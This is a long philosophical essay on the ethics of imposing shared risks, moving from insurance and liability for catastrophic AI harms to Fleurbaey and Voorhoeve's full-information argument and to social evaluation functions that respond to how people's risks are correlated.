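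The AI company Anthropic acknowledged the problem in its share prospectus in October 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, puts the limit of commercial cover for one company at about $20 billion. That would compensate 40,000 people at $500,000 each.

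Several proposals go further. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests an insurer owned by the leading AI companies, which would in effect insure one another. It also suggests catastrophe bonds, which pass some of the risk to investors, and a rule that makes the rest of the industry pay when the responsible company can't. For some catastrophic harms, companies would be liable even if they had not been careless, as nuclear operators are. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, also favor a jointly owned insurer. They expect it to enforce safety standards and fund research because its members' money would be at stake.

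These arrangements could compensate the victims of a disaster that kills thousands but leaves the economy working, though not the victims of extinction, which Trout calls obviously uninsurable on the commercial market. But he expects precautions against smaller catastrophes to also reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that the two have common causes. He also suggests that the government could charge AI companies premiums for the disasters that no insurer will cover. The premiums would work as a tax on risk, and the government could spend the money on safety.

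A contractualist has some reason to prefer spending the money on safety work to handing it out. Ten dollars is worth the same to someone whether or not the risk is shared, but safety work on a shared risk protects everyone at once. If $80 billion, or about ten dollars per person, would lower the risk of extinction by more than one in a million, people who would accept ten dollars to bear a one-in-a-million risk should prefer the safety work.

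### Unequal gains from AI

AI developers are not quite like the airlines in Jeb's case, because they and their families would also die in an extinction. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic warned that leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and "our" presumably includes the researcher's own. Slavny's *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate* (2014) argues that who should pay for accidental harm depends less on whether the risk was mutual than on who could have avoided it and who benefited. By that standard, developers would be strong candidates for liability even though they share the risk, since they can choose not to build a dangerous system and they gain far more from it than most people do. Anthropic's own prospectus, as Nolan quotes it, warns that AI could "concentrate power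 and wealth both within and between countries".

They have also chosen the risk, and most people haven't. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic warns investors in the prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors can read this and decide whether to buy shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus contains little about the risks to everyone else. Nobody can escape a risk of extinction by moving, as someone who lives under a flight path might. Cai (2023), in *Risk and justice*, argues that subjecting people to risk sets back their basic interest in autonomy. If so, people have a complaint about the risk itself that, like the complaint about fear, counts in full. They would have the same kind of complaint against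 an independent risk that they couldn't escape. But if developers needed everyone's consent, any one person could stop a technology that would help all the others.

Developers can reply that the others do gain. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a letter in which Anthropic's founders say the company exists in large part "to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". If AI leads to cures that reach everyone, building it might be more like letting ambulances run red lights than like flying over Jeb's farm.

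A shared risk benefits everyone ex ante only if each person's gain exceeds her own expected loss. Suppose AI brings a 1% risk of extinction soon, along with medical advances that add three months to everyone's life on average. The risk shortens the life expectancy of an eighty-year-old with eight years left by about one month, so she gains about two months overall. It shortens that of a twenty-year-old with sixty years left by about seven months, so she loses about four. Although everyone faces the same risk and receives the same benefit, the twenty-year-old has the stronger complaint on the ex ante view, so the developers should not go ahead.

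Some people would gain much more than three months. Suppose a patient is certain to die without a cure that only AI can provide and, for simplicity, that nobody else benefits. If *p* is the chance of extinction and *h* is the strength of a complaint against certain death, the patient's complaint against a ban on AI is (1 − *p*) × *h*, because she would still die if AI caused extinction. Everyone else's complaint against AI is *p* × *h*. A contractualist who compares complaints one at a time, on either the ex ante or the ex post view, must therefore let developers risk everyone's life to save this patient if the chance of extinction is below 50%.

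That is very hard to accept, and contractualists can avoid it in two ways. With partial aggregation, they can add up everyone else's complaints once *p* is large enough to make those complaints relevant. Or they can give more weight to the others' complaints because the others are asking not to be endangered, while the patient is asking for aid. The second option would make the difference between creating a risk and failing to remove one important again, but contractualists would then need to answer Lenman's question about what counts as imposing a harm directly.

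Cai's point about achieving a similar benefit at lower risk suggests a compromise in which developers go more slowly, so that the cures arrive later but more safely. Most people could accept this, but a patient who would die during the delay could not. If a five-year wait lowered the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%, her complaint against waiting would be 0.98*h*, while each person whom the delay protects would have a complaint of 0.01*h* against not waiting.

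## The full-information argument and why it stops at shared fates

Developers who say that everyone stands to gain from a risky technology are relying on ex ante Pareto, the principle that we should choose an option if it gives everyone better prospects. Frick defends this principle with the case of Clara. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* that egalitarians should sometimes reject it, because following it can mean choosing an option they know they would reject if they had all the facts.

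The full-information argument starts from a 2009 decision by the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force on whether to recommend routine breast cancer screening for all women in their forties. Screening and follow-up tests cause some physical and psychological harm. The Task Force judged that the expected harm to each woman modestly outweighed the expected benefit, so it recommended against routine screening. But a few of these women have cancers that screening would catch in time. Screening would be far better for them, because without it they would die early and be among the worst off.

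### Two medicines for two children

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve isolate the problem with a case in which two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will soon go blind. A stranger, Teresa, can make one of two medicines, and she must give the same one to both boys.

The *equal medicine* leaves both boys with a considerable visual impairment. They won't be able to recognise a friend across the street, and they will read newsprint only with difficulty. The *risky medicine* saves one boy's sight completely and leaves the other able to make out only basic shapes at a short distance. Each boy has an even chance of being the one whose sight is saved.

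Suppose full sight is worth 1, the considerable impairment 0.8 and the severe one 0.65. The equal medicine then gives each boy 0.8. The risky medicine gives each boy an expected value of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.65 = 0.825, so ex ante Pareto favors it. These values already account for how dangerous the gamble is for a child, because Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve define the scale so that one option has a higher expected value for a boy than another only if a rational guardian, thinking of him alone, would prefer it.

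Now suppose Teresa knows that the risky medicine would cure Adam. The equal medicine would give each boy 0.8, while the risky medicine would give Adam 1 and Bill 0.65. The risky medicine has the higher total, 1.65 against 1.6. But Teresa is an egalitarian and thinks an extra 0.15 for the boy who would be worse off matters more than an extra 0.2 for the boy who would be better off, so she chooses the equal medicine. If she knew instead that the risky medicine would cure Bill, she would choose the equal medicine for Adam's sake.

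In fact she doesn't know which boy it would cure, only that it would cure one of them. Since she would choose the equal medicine in either case, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose the equal medicine now. They call the rule behind this the *Principle of Full Information*: if you know that you would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state of the world, you should rank them that way already.

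They extend the principle to cases where full information might leave you indifferent. Suppose a third medicine has an even chance of giving Adam 1 and Bill 0.65, and otherwise gives both boys 0.8. With full information, Teresa would never prefer this medicine to the equal one and might prefer the equal one, so she should choose the equal one. Zameska's argument for destroying the closed box has a similar form, since that was the only choice sure to be justifiable. But Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, finds this extension much less compelling than the basic principle, because the two options may turn out to be equally good.

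Fleurbaey also gives a larger-scale example, in which climate change will either benefit people at high latitudes and harm people near the equator, or do the reverse. In both cases, the final distribution of well-being will be much worse than it is now. If everyone's possible gains balance their possible losses, the change is harmless according to a view based only on individual prospects, even though everyone can be sure that it will do great damage.

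### What the guardians know

Teresa could try to defend the risky medicine by telling each boy that she did her best for him with the information she had. Frick's doctors say much the same to the children they vaccinate. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think this defense gives too much weight to ignorance. Suppose Teresa knows that the risky medicine would cure Adam, but the boys' guardians don't know which boy it would cure, and both ask her for it. She plainly can't justify giving it to Bill on the grounds that his guardian wanted it. She also couldn't justify it that way if she didn't know which boy it would cure but could easily have found out.

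Teresa should therefore want to hear from guardians who know what each medicine would do. In the original case she can't consult any, but she can work out that the uninformed guardians would stop agreeing if they learned the facts, because one boy would do better with the risky medicine and the other with the equal one. Mongin (2017) calls agreement without shared reasons *spurious unanimity* and denies that it has any normative standing. The guardians' agreement seems to fit this description, since Adam's guardian hopes for one result and Bill's for the opposite.

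One might object that fully informed guardians are impossible if an indeterministic process will settle which boy recovers, as in Wheel, because there is no fact yet for them to know. Fleurbaey's version of the argument uses an omniscient being who shares your values instead of guardians. If you could find out what this being wanted you to choose, you should obviously choose it, and you can find out whenever the answer would be the same in every state. It doesn't seem to matter whether the state is settled yet, because the equal medicine leads to the better distribution however things turn out.

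This reply is more persuasive for egalitarians than for contractualists like Steuwer. He could agree that the equal medicine leads to the better distribution and still deny that either boy has a strong complaint against the risky medicine while each has an even chance of a cure.

### Would it be different if they were adults?

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve make Adam and Bill children to set aside the question of respecting their choices. If Adam and Bill were rational adults with the same information as Teresa, both would ask for the risky medicine, and refusing them would seem paternalistic.

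In reply, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that Teresa promotes people's autonomy by deferring to preferences based on incomplete information. They also think that autonomy requires deference only about choices a person has a right to make. The medicine belongs to Teresa, so giving both men the equal one doesn't interfere with any such choice.

The first reply seems too strong on its own. Patients who agree to surgery don't know how it will turn out, but we still think surgeons should respect their decisions. The second is better, but it depends on Teresa's position as a benefactor. A government that exposes people to a danger isn't just deciding how to give away its own property, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve note that their stylized cases don't involve imposing harm.

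Hyams (2015), in *Hypothetical choice, egalitarianism, and the separateness of persons*, suggests another way people's wishes could matter. He argues that a disadvantage from an unchosen risk is worse if the person would have declined the risk. Adam and Bill would have accepted theirs, so the loser's disadvantage is less bad for that reason. Teresa can take this into account without giving up the Principle of Full Information, because whichever of them loses would have accepted the risk. (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve treat the fairness of equal chances in the same way.) If this makes the unequal outcome acceptable to her, she should choose the risky medicine, as she would with full information.

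Teresa's role matters too. If Adam and Bill had each hired her to pursue his expected interests, she might have good reason to do what both wanted. Similarly, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that doctors acting as a woman's agents shouldn't advise her to have a test that is bad for her in expectation. But the Task Force also has public duties. It could, for example, take money from services that benefit every woman slightly and spend it on reducing false alarms, so that screening was no longer bad in expectation for the women who had it. Losing those services might still leave each woman's overall prospects slightly worse than with no routine screening. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think the Task Force could have reason to do this even then, because it would prevent many early deaths.

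### When both boys win or both lose

Suppose instead that the risky medicine will either save both boys' sight or leave both severely impaired, with an even chance of each. Each boy still expects 0.825. If Teresa knew that the risky medicine would work, she would choose it, and each boy would gain 0.2 compared with the equal medicine. If she knew that it would fail, she would choose the equal medicine and spare each boy a loss of 0.15. Since she doesn't know which will happen, she can't tell what she would choose with full information.

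Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve acknowledge that their argument implies nothing about cases in which only one person's interests are at stake or everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated. Informed guardians would never disagree in such cases, so Teresa would have no conflict to settle in favor of the worse-off boy. The uninformed guardians' agreement isn't spurious either, because both hope for the same result.

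The table includes a version in which the risky medicine works or fails for each boy separately.

| How the boys' results are related | Possible result of the risky medicine | Chance | Better medicine with full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | One boy gets 1, the other 0.65 | 100% | Equal |
| Separate | Both get 1 | 25% | Risky |
| | One boy gets 1, the other 0.65 | 50% | Equal |
| | Both get 0.65 | 25% | Equal |
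| Shared | Both get 1 | 50% | Risky |
| | Both get 0.65 | 50% | Equal |

Each boy's prospects are the same in every row, but the principle settles the choice only in the first. With separate results, Teresa would choose the equal medicine in three cases out of four if she had full information, and the one exception is enough to prevent the principle from settling the choice.

Other people's well-being can also matter when a group shares a gamble. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, imagine a gamble in which Albert, whose sight is worth 0.8, either gains full sight or loses some of what he has, while Bob stays at 0.8 either way. Both results make the two boys unequal. If inequality is bad in itself, this counts against the gamble, and the largest loss we may let Albert risk is smaller than if we considered him alone. In Gas, Californians are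 in Albert's position and everyone else is in Bob's. If the gas threatened all of humanity, nobody would be in Bob's position.

### From eyesight to deaths

This example applies the full-information argument to deaths, which Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve don't do. Suppose ten million people have hay fever, and a government can cure them all with a treatment that gives each of them a one-in-a-million risk of death. Life without hay fever is worth 1, life with it 0.99, and death 0. The treatment raises each person's expected well-being from 0.99 to 0.999999, so ex ante Pareto favors it. Suppose also that nobody with full information should let a person die to cure other people's hay fever, however many people would be cured.

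This last assumption is important because the Principle of Full Information doesn't specify how to rank outcomes. Someone who thinks that ten million cures outweigh ten deaths would choose the treatment if fully informed, so the principle would support it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's own egalitarian gives extra weight to the worst off but doesn't put their smallest gain above every gain to others.

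| | One-victim risk in each of ten regions | Independent risk | All-or-none risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of death | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that nobody dies | 0 | About 1 in 22,000 | 999,999 in a million |
| Principle of Full Information | Rules out the treatment | Silent | Silent |

In the first column, the treatment kills exactly one of the million people in each region. If the government knew who would die, it would not go ahead, whoever they were, so it shouldn't go ahead now, when it doesn't know.

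If the risk is all-or-none, a government with full information would use the treatment if it was going to be harmless and reject it if it was going to kill everyone. If the risks are independent, some people will almost certainly die, but there is a small chance that nobody will, in which case everyone would be better off with the treatment. So, strictly speaking, the principle doesn't settle this case either.

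The extension to cases of possible indifference doesn't help, because people strictly prefer the treatment when it cures them and kills nobody. If it cured nothing, people with full information would never prefer it, and the principle would rule it out under any pattern of risk. But if it is possible that nobody will die, even a trivial benefit, such as one day without sneezing, is enough to stop the principle from ruling the treatment out.

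The principle could count against an all-or-none risk if the risk caused enough fear. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve note that a correct description of an outcome includes the effects of not knowing about it in advance. Their example is watching the Oxford and Cambridge boat race, which may be more enjoyable if you don't know who will win. Similarly, people who had taken a treatment with an all-or-none risk might spend years afraid that it would kill them. If this fear was worse for each of them than hay fever, the treatment would leave everyone worse off even if nobody died, so full information would always count against it.

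### Is almost certain good enough?

It is hard to believe that a one-in-22,000 chance of no deaths makes a moral difference. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also need to address such chances for their argument to cover breast cancer screening. Women's cancers are largely independent, so there is a tiny probability that screening would save nobody and only do harm.

The obvious amendment, that you should choose whatever you would *almost certainly* choose with full information, is a bad rule. On almost every car journey, a driver with full information wouldn't bother with a seat belt, because there will be no crash, so under this rule drivers shouldn't wear one. The rule would also support the all-or-none treatment, not merely fail to rule it out, since there is a 99.9999% probability that full information would favor the treatment. This would be true even if the benefit were so small that the risk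 was a bad bet for everyone.

The rule fails because it ignores how much is at stake in the unlikely states. One could add up the probability-weighted gains and losses in every state, but Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument is meant to work without this. They assume only that if you would make the same choice in every state, you should make it in advance. Fleurbaey likewise limits his conditions to cases where one is "absolutely sure of the final preference", although the formal criterion he derives weights states by probability.

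The argument can be extended to near-certainty without a full theory of this kind. A slightly worse treatment might carry the same independent risks but, if nobody would otherwise die, kill one person chosen at random. This treatment always kills someone, so the Principle of Full Information rules it out. The original treatment's only advantage is a one-in-22,000 chance of sparing one life. If it is clearly wrong to use the worse treatment, such a small improvement can hardly make it right to use the original.

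This is close to Steuwer's point about the coin that might land on its edge. It doesn't require a cut-off, because the argument gets weaker as the chance of no deaths increases. In Guns, that chance is 37%, so someone could reasonably think it makes the difference between a wrong choice and a permissible one.

The same reasoning does not work against an all-or-none risk. To give the all-or-none treatment a victim in every state, we would have to add a death in 999,999 cases out of a million. The altered treatment would then almost certainly cause one more death than the original, so the original could easily be right even though the altered version would be wrong.

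### What silence leaves open

The principle neither supports nor rules out a shared gamble, however good or terrible the gamble is. Suppose the chance that the hay fever treatment kills everyone is 10% instead of one in a million. Each person's expected well-being with the treatment is then 0.9, well below the 0.99 they would have without it, and nobody should want it. But a government with full information would still use the treatment if it was going to be harmless and reject it if it was going to kill everyone. So the full-information argument's failure to rule out a shared risk isn't evidence that the risk is acceptable.

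Someone who defends the one-in-a-million version has to rely on the ex ante reason that it is a good bet for each person. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument doesn't refute this reason, and both of them accept it in some cases. They think it is appropriate to balance people's possible gains and losses by their expected interests if everyone in the gamble will end up equally well off and we consider them in isolation from others. Fleurbaey makes a similar requirement one of his axioms. He argues that if there will be perfect equality whatever happens, the population is like one person taking a risk, so we should follow the expected interests that all its members share.

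But people who share a fate don't always end up equally well off. If the treatment killed everyone, a victim aged eighty would have had a long life and a victim aged twenty a short one. The population is no longer quite like one person taking a risk, so Fleurbaey's axiom doesn't apply. An egalitarian who cares about whole lives would have a further reason to avoid the disaster, because it would leave the youngest victims much worse off than the oldest, so she might reject a treatment that improved everyone's prospects only slightly.

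## Which social evaluation functions respond to correlation

The Principle of Full Information can't settle whether to take a shared gamble because it provides no way to weigh a good state against a bad one. To compare such a gamble with other options, an egalitarian needs a *social evaluation function*, a formula that turns everyone's possible levels of well-being into a single score for each option. Philosophers and economists have proposed many of these, and some give a risk a better score when people share it.

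A small example can distinguish the social evaluation functions. Ann and Bob each have a 50% chance of dying, and the risk is one-victim (exactly one of them dies), independent, or all-or-none (both die or neither does). Life is worth 1 and death 0.

*Utilitarianism* weights the average well-being in each outcome by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. Two other functions give priority to people who are badly off by using a transformation *g* that rises more slowly as well-being increases. The square root, for example, rises as much between 0 and 0.25 as it does between 0.25 and 1. *Ex ante egalitarianism* applies *g* to each person's expected well-being and averages the results. *Additive ex post prioritarianism* applies *g* to each person's well-being in each outcome, then averages across people and takes the expectation.

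*Ex post maximin* scores each outcome by the well-being of whoever is worst off in it. The last function, Fleurbaey's *expected equally distributed equivalent* (EEDE), takes the expected value of the outcomes' *equally distributed equivalents*. An outcome's equally distributed equivalent is the level of well-being that would be as good if everyone had it. Suppose Ann lives, with well-being 1, and Bob dies, with well-being 0. The average of the square roots of their well-being is 0.5, the same as if both had 0.25. This outcome is therefore as good as one in which both have 0.25, although their average well-being is 0.5.

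In the table, *E* stands for the expected value and *u* for a person's well-being, and *g* is the square root.

| Function | Formula | One-victim | Independent | All-or-none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | *E*[average of *u*] | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ex ante egalitarianism | average of √*E*[*u*] | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Additive ex post prioritarianism | *E*[average of √*u*] | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
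| Ex post maximin | *E*[lowest *u*] | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| EEDE | *E*[(average of √*u*)²] | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

Correlation makes no difference to the first three. For ex ante egalitarianism this is obvious, because the only inputs are Ann's expected well-being and Bob's. For the other two, it follows from a basic fact about probability:

*E*[*g*(*u*₁) + *g*(*u*₂)] = *E*[*g*(*u*₁)] + *E*[*g*(*u*₂)]

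The expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, whether or not the terms are correlated. The first term on the right depends only on Ann's chances and the second only on Bob's, and the same holds for any number of people and any *g*. Utilitarianism is the case in which *g* leaves well-being unchanged. So additive ex post prioritarianism does not respond to correlation, even though it evaluates final outcomes and gives more weight to those who are worse off in them. When everyone's life is worth 1 and everyone's death 0, it ranks options by the expected number of deaths, as utilitarianism does.

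### What the second death costs

With the EEDE, the first death lowers the value of the outcome from 1 to 0.25, a loss of 0.75, and the second lowers it from 0.25 to 0, a loss of only 0.25. A one-victim risk always involves only the larger loss, while an all-or-none risk always combines the larger loss with the smaller one.

This explains the scores for any number of people, provided that the function is impartial and everyone's life and death are worth the same. The outcome's value then depends only on how many people die. If *N* is the number of deaths and *c*ₖ is the cost of the *k*-th death, then:

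expected loss = *c*₁ × P(*N* ≥ 1) + *c*₂ × P(*N* ≥ 2) + …

These are the same probabilities as in Steuwer's ranking from the worst-off person down. If every death costs the same, the loss is proportional to expected deaths and correlation doesn't matter. If each further death costs less than the one before, the all-or-none risk has the smallest loss. Maximin is the extreme case, in which the first death costs everything and the others nothing, so the loss is just the chance that someone dies. That is also the number by which Otsuka proposed discounting the victim's complaint. (If each further death costs more, the order is reversed, as with functions that penalise large death tolls.)

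In a 2012 paper, Fleurbaey and the philosopher Luc Bovens studied prospects in which each person either lives or dies. They began with two people who face independent risks, then considered larger groups and dependent risks. To evaluate an outcome in such cases, an impartial observer needs to know only how many people survive, so the dispute about correlated and anti-correlated risks is entirely about how bad each additional death is compared with the one before.

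Steuwer would object that a second death is no less bad for the person who dies. An egalitarian can agree, but reply that the first death also makes Ann and Bob very unequal and the second removes that inequality, so the second death does less harm overall. It still does harm, since the outcome scores 0.25 with one dead and 0 with both dead. Anyone who sees nothing good in equality between two dead people will find this reply hard to accept, and should probably prefer one of the additive functions.

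### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a social evaluation function can respond to correlation only if at least one of three conditions fails. The conditions are that each individual maximises expected utility, that an observer who judges on behalf of society does so too, and that the observer follows the ex ante Pareto principle. As Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015) state the theorem in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, if all three hold, the observer's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant. Such a sum can't respond to correlation.

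Harsanyi saw this as an argument for utilitarianism, but many egalitarians have seen it as a problem. Fleurbaey and colleagues say that egalitarians must choose between irrationality and paternalism. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that the conclusion holds approximately when the assumptions are nearly satisfied, so relaxing them slightly doesn't help egalitarians much.

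The conflict is even more direct with correlation. The full ex ante Pareto principle implies that two options are equally good if each person has the same prospects in both. Ann and Bob each have the same prospects in all three patterns, so the principle implies that the patterns are equally good. Maximin and the EEDE do not rank all three equally. Additive ex post prioritarianism also violates the principle, but it does not respond to correlation.

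### Fleurbaey's theorem

Fleurbaey keeps only the part of the ex ante Pareto principle that he finds compelling. He uses three axioms:

1. **Dominance.** If one option leads to a better outcome than another in every possible state, it is the better option. (A weaker form, which also suffices for the theorem, replaces "better" with "at least as good" in both places.)
2. **Pareto for equal risk.** If two options would each leave everyone equally well off whatever happens, the one that gives everyone higher expected well-being is better.
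3. **Pareto for no risk.** If two options involve no risk and everyone is better off with one of them, that one is better.

He proves that any ranking that satisfies these axioms must prefer the option with the higher expected equally distributed equivalent. The idea of the proof is easiest to see with Ann and Bob's independent risks.

By Pareto for no risk, each outcome has an equivalent. Two people who both have a very high level of well-being are better off than Ann alive and Bob dead, two people with a very low level are worse off, and as the shared level rises there is exactly one point where the comparison switches. With the square root, that point is 0.25. We can now replace each outcome with its equal version. If just one of them would have died, both now get 0.25. If both would have lived or both would have died, nothing changes. By dominance, the new gamble is as good as the old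 one, since its outcome is equally good in every state. (The actual proof moves the equal levels up or down by a tiny amount so that it can use the axioms in their weak forms.)

The new gamble gives both people a well-being of 1 with probability 1/4, 0.25 with probability 1/2 and 0 with probability 1/4. They are equally well off in every outcome, so by Pareto for equal risk, the gamble's value is their expected well-being, 0.375.

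The theorem doesn't determine how much inequality matters. The axioms are satisfied both by a utilitarian function, where the equivalent of an outcome is its average well-being, and by a maximin function, where it is the lowest level in the outcome. But the axioms do fix the score of an all-or-none risk to people who are otherwise equal. That score is each person's expected well-being, which is 0.5 in the example however strongly we dislike inequality. The EEDE therefore gives the other patterns a lower score because they would leave some people alive and others dead, not because it adds a bonus for dying together.

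Of the other two functions, ex ante egalitarianism violates dominance, for the reason Fleurbaey illustrated with climate change, and additive ex post prioritarianism violates Pareto for equal risk. Suppose everyone could either have 0.36 for certain or take a shared gamble, with a 50% chance that they all get 1 and a 50% chance that they all get 0. The gamble is worth 0.5 to each person, so everyone prefers it. But the additive function uses square roots, which gives the certain option a score of 0.6 and the gamble a score of 0.5, so it rejects the gamble. There would be no inequality either way, so it is hard to see why concern for the worse off would justify rejecting what everyone prefers.

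Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, defends the additive function and doubts that Pareto for equal risk is compelling enough to justify the drawbacks of the EEDE. He points out that the axiom can require a gamble that will almost certainly leave everyone worse off. Suppose everyone has 50 for certain, and the alternative is a 0.1% chance that everyone gets a huge prize and a 99.9% chance that everyone gets 10. The axiom requires the gamble once the prize is above 40,010. This is uncomfortable, but Adler's own function, with the square root, also ranks the gamble above the certain 50 once the prize is above about 15.3 million. The problem seems to come from tiny chances of huge benefits, and it arises for most theories that use expected values.

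Pareto for equal risk doesn't cover victims of different ages. Fleurbaey identifies a family of functions that handles these cases better, the *ex post generalised Gini* functions. These rank people from worst off to best off in each outcome, calculate the expected well-being at each place, and give lower places more weight. They follow everyone's expected interests whenever nobody overtakes anybody else from one state to another. A disaster that would kill everyone meets this condition if, for instance, they would otherwise all live equally long and good lives, because the old never end up worse off than the young, even though the gap between them changes.

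### A one per cent risk to a large population

Under the EEDE with a square root, if life is worth 1 and death 0, the equally distributed equivalent of an outcome is the square of the share of people who survive. In a large population, its expected value is almost exactly the probability that two different people picked at random both survive. The function responds to correlation because this probability depends on how people's risks are correlated as well as on each person's risk.

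Suppose everyone has a 1% risk of death. If the risks are independent, the probability that any two people both survive is 0.99², or about 0.98, so the loss is about 0.02. If either everyone dies or no one does, that probability is 0.99 and the loss is 0.01. If the risk were certain to kill exactly 1% of the population, the loss would also be about 0.02.

The difference is large enough to outweigh tens of millions of deaths. For eight billion people, a 1% all-or-none risk means 80 million expected deaths. The function ranks this as better than an independent risk of 0.6%, which would kill about 48 million, and as roughly equal to an independent risk of 0.5%, which would kill about 40 million. Many people will reject the square root for this reason alone.

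But a pattern of risk can rank above another and still be unacceptable. With no risk, the score would be 1. The all-or-none risk is as bad as a certain loss of 1% of everyone's well-being, so only a benefit at least that large could justify it. For example, the hay fever treatment raises everyone who survives from 0.99 to 1. If its risk were 1% and all-or-none, it would score exactly 0.99 and only break even. If the risks were independent, it would break even at about 0.5%.

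At the original risk of one in a million, the function ranks the treatment above no treatment under every pattern. The ten expected deaths among ten million people lower its value by at most about 0.000002, while the cure raises it by 0.01. Maximin would rank the treatment below no treatment if somebody was certain to die, and above it if the risk was all-or-none. So being sensitive to correlation doesn't make a function contractualist, because the EEDE adds up small benefits to many people, and with a square root these can outweigh a few deaths.

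These figures also depend on treating death as worth 0, as if the person had never had any well-being. Adler measures well-being over whole lives, so someone who dies in middle age has already had a good deal of well-being. Suppose a life that ends now is worth 0.5 and one that continues is worth 1. A 1% all-or-none risk then causes an expected loss of 0.005, and an independent one causes a loss of about 0.00585. The independent risk is 17% worse instead of nearly twice as bad.

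Adler's own example has two people with unequal lives. Raj's life is worth 36 if he dies now and 100 if he survives, and Sadie's is worth 64 or 144. Each has a 50% chance of surviving. With the square root, the EEDE is 85 if they survive or die together, 83 if their chances are independent, and 81 if exactly one survives. The order is the same as before, but a small difference in individual risks would be enough to change it.

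### People who run no risk

A function that responds to correlation usually also responds to people whom the decision doesn't affect. In one of Fleurbaey's cases, a hazard threatens two members of a larger population and everyone else is safe. The EEDE still ranks an all-or-none risk above independent risks, and independent risks above a one-victim risk, but the gaps depend on how many other people there are. When Ann and Bob are the whole population, the losses are 0.5, 0.625 and 0.75 respectively. When they belong to a group of ten, the losses are 0.18, 0.185 and 0.19.

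Counting people whom neither option affects can even reverse a decision. Suppose the philanthropist Arthur can either save ten patients or fund research that lowers by five in ten million the risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill a hundred million people, including the patients. If we count only those hundred million and use the square root, the research adds five ten-millionths to the score and the treatment adds two, so Arthur should fund the research. With a sixth root, which expresses a much stronger aversion to inequality, the treatment adds six ten-millionths and the research still adds five, so he should treat the patients. But if we also count everyone else in the world, all of whom are safe, the catastrophe would leave nearly eight billion survivors and so create an enormous inequality. The research is then worth almost five times as much as the treatment, and Arthur should fund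 it.

A natural response is to require that bystanders never matter in this way. Requirements of this kind are called *separability* requirements. Fleurbaey considers a modest one that applies when the members of a group share a gamble and always end up equally well off. They may follow their own expected interests if everyone outside the group faces no risk and is unaffected. He proves that this requirement and dominance together imply a weighted form of utilitarianism. An example with a fair coin shows why.

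| Option | Ann if heads | Ann if tails | Bob if heads | Bob if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gamble | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ann gambles alone | 4.01 | 0.01 | 2 | 2 |
| Both share a gamble | 2.99 | 0.99 | 2.99 | 0.99 |

Ann's own gamble has an expected value of 2.01 for her and doesn't affect Bob, so by separability it is better than not gambling. Not gambling is better than the shared gamble, which has an expected value of only 1.99 for each of them. So Ann's gamble is better than the shared gamble. But anyone who cares even moderately about inequality will prefer the shared gamble's outcome whichever way the coin lands. If it lands heads, both have 2.99, instead of 4.01 for Ann and 2 for Bob. If it lands tails, both have 0.99, instead of 0.01 for Ann and 2 for Bob. By dominance, the shared gamble is then better than Ann's, which contradicts the earlier ranking.

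Fleurbaey admits this is a serious challenge. Separability is hard to reject, because Ann's gamble isn't sure to harm anyone and the only inequality it creates is between her and someone the gamble doesn't affect.

### Counting the dead

The people who most clearly face no risk are the dead. If the EEDE applies to everyone who ever lives, the value of a present risk depends on how well past generations did. Including the dead also makes correlation matter much less. Suppose there are ten dead people for every living one, and all of the dead had lives worth 1. With the square root, an independent 1% risk to the living is then only about 5% worse than an all-or-none risk, but nearly twice as bad if we leave out the dead. This is because if everyone now alive died, they would be worse off than most people who have ever lived, so their deaths would no longer preserve equality.

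Leaving out the dead is simpler, but then the population changes over time. A plan that looks best today may look worse in fifty years merely because some people have died. Fleurbaey calls this dependence on the date a deep failure of rationality, though he doubts it would cause much trouble in practice, since few choices leave the present generation unaffected. He also sees some sense in including the dead, because we may reasonably worry about gambles that could leave future people worse off than their ancestors. He compares this worry to the idea of sustainability.

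Adler sees the loss of separability as a decisive reason to prefer the additive function, partly on practical grounds. A regulator who uses the additive function needs only each person's own chances and can ignore anyone the policy doesn't affect. With the EEDE, she also needs to know how likely people are to die together. She can't assume their risks are independent, because people often live near the same factory or buy the same faulty product. This is a real burden, but it hardly arises when the danger would clearly kill everyone.

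His other argument appeals to a fully informed adviser. He constructs two policies that affect Charles and Deb but not Ernie. The EEDE ranks the first policy slightly higher when Ernie is well off and the second slightly higher when he is badly off. An adviser who shared the prioritarian's view of outcomes and knew which state was actual would never change her ranking because of Ernie. So a decision maker who uses the EEDE knows that this adviser would disagree with at least one of its two rankings.

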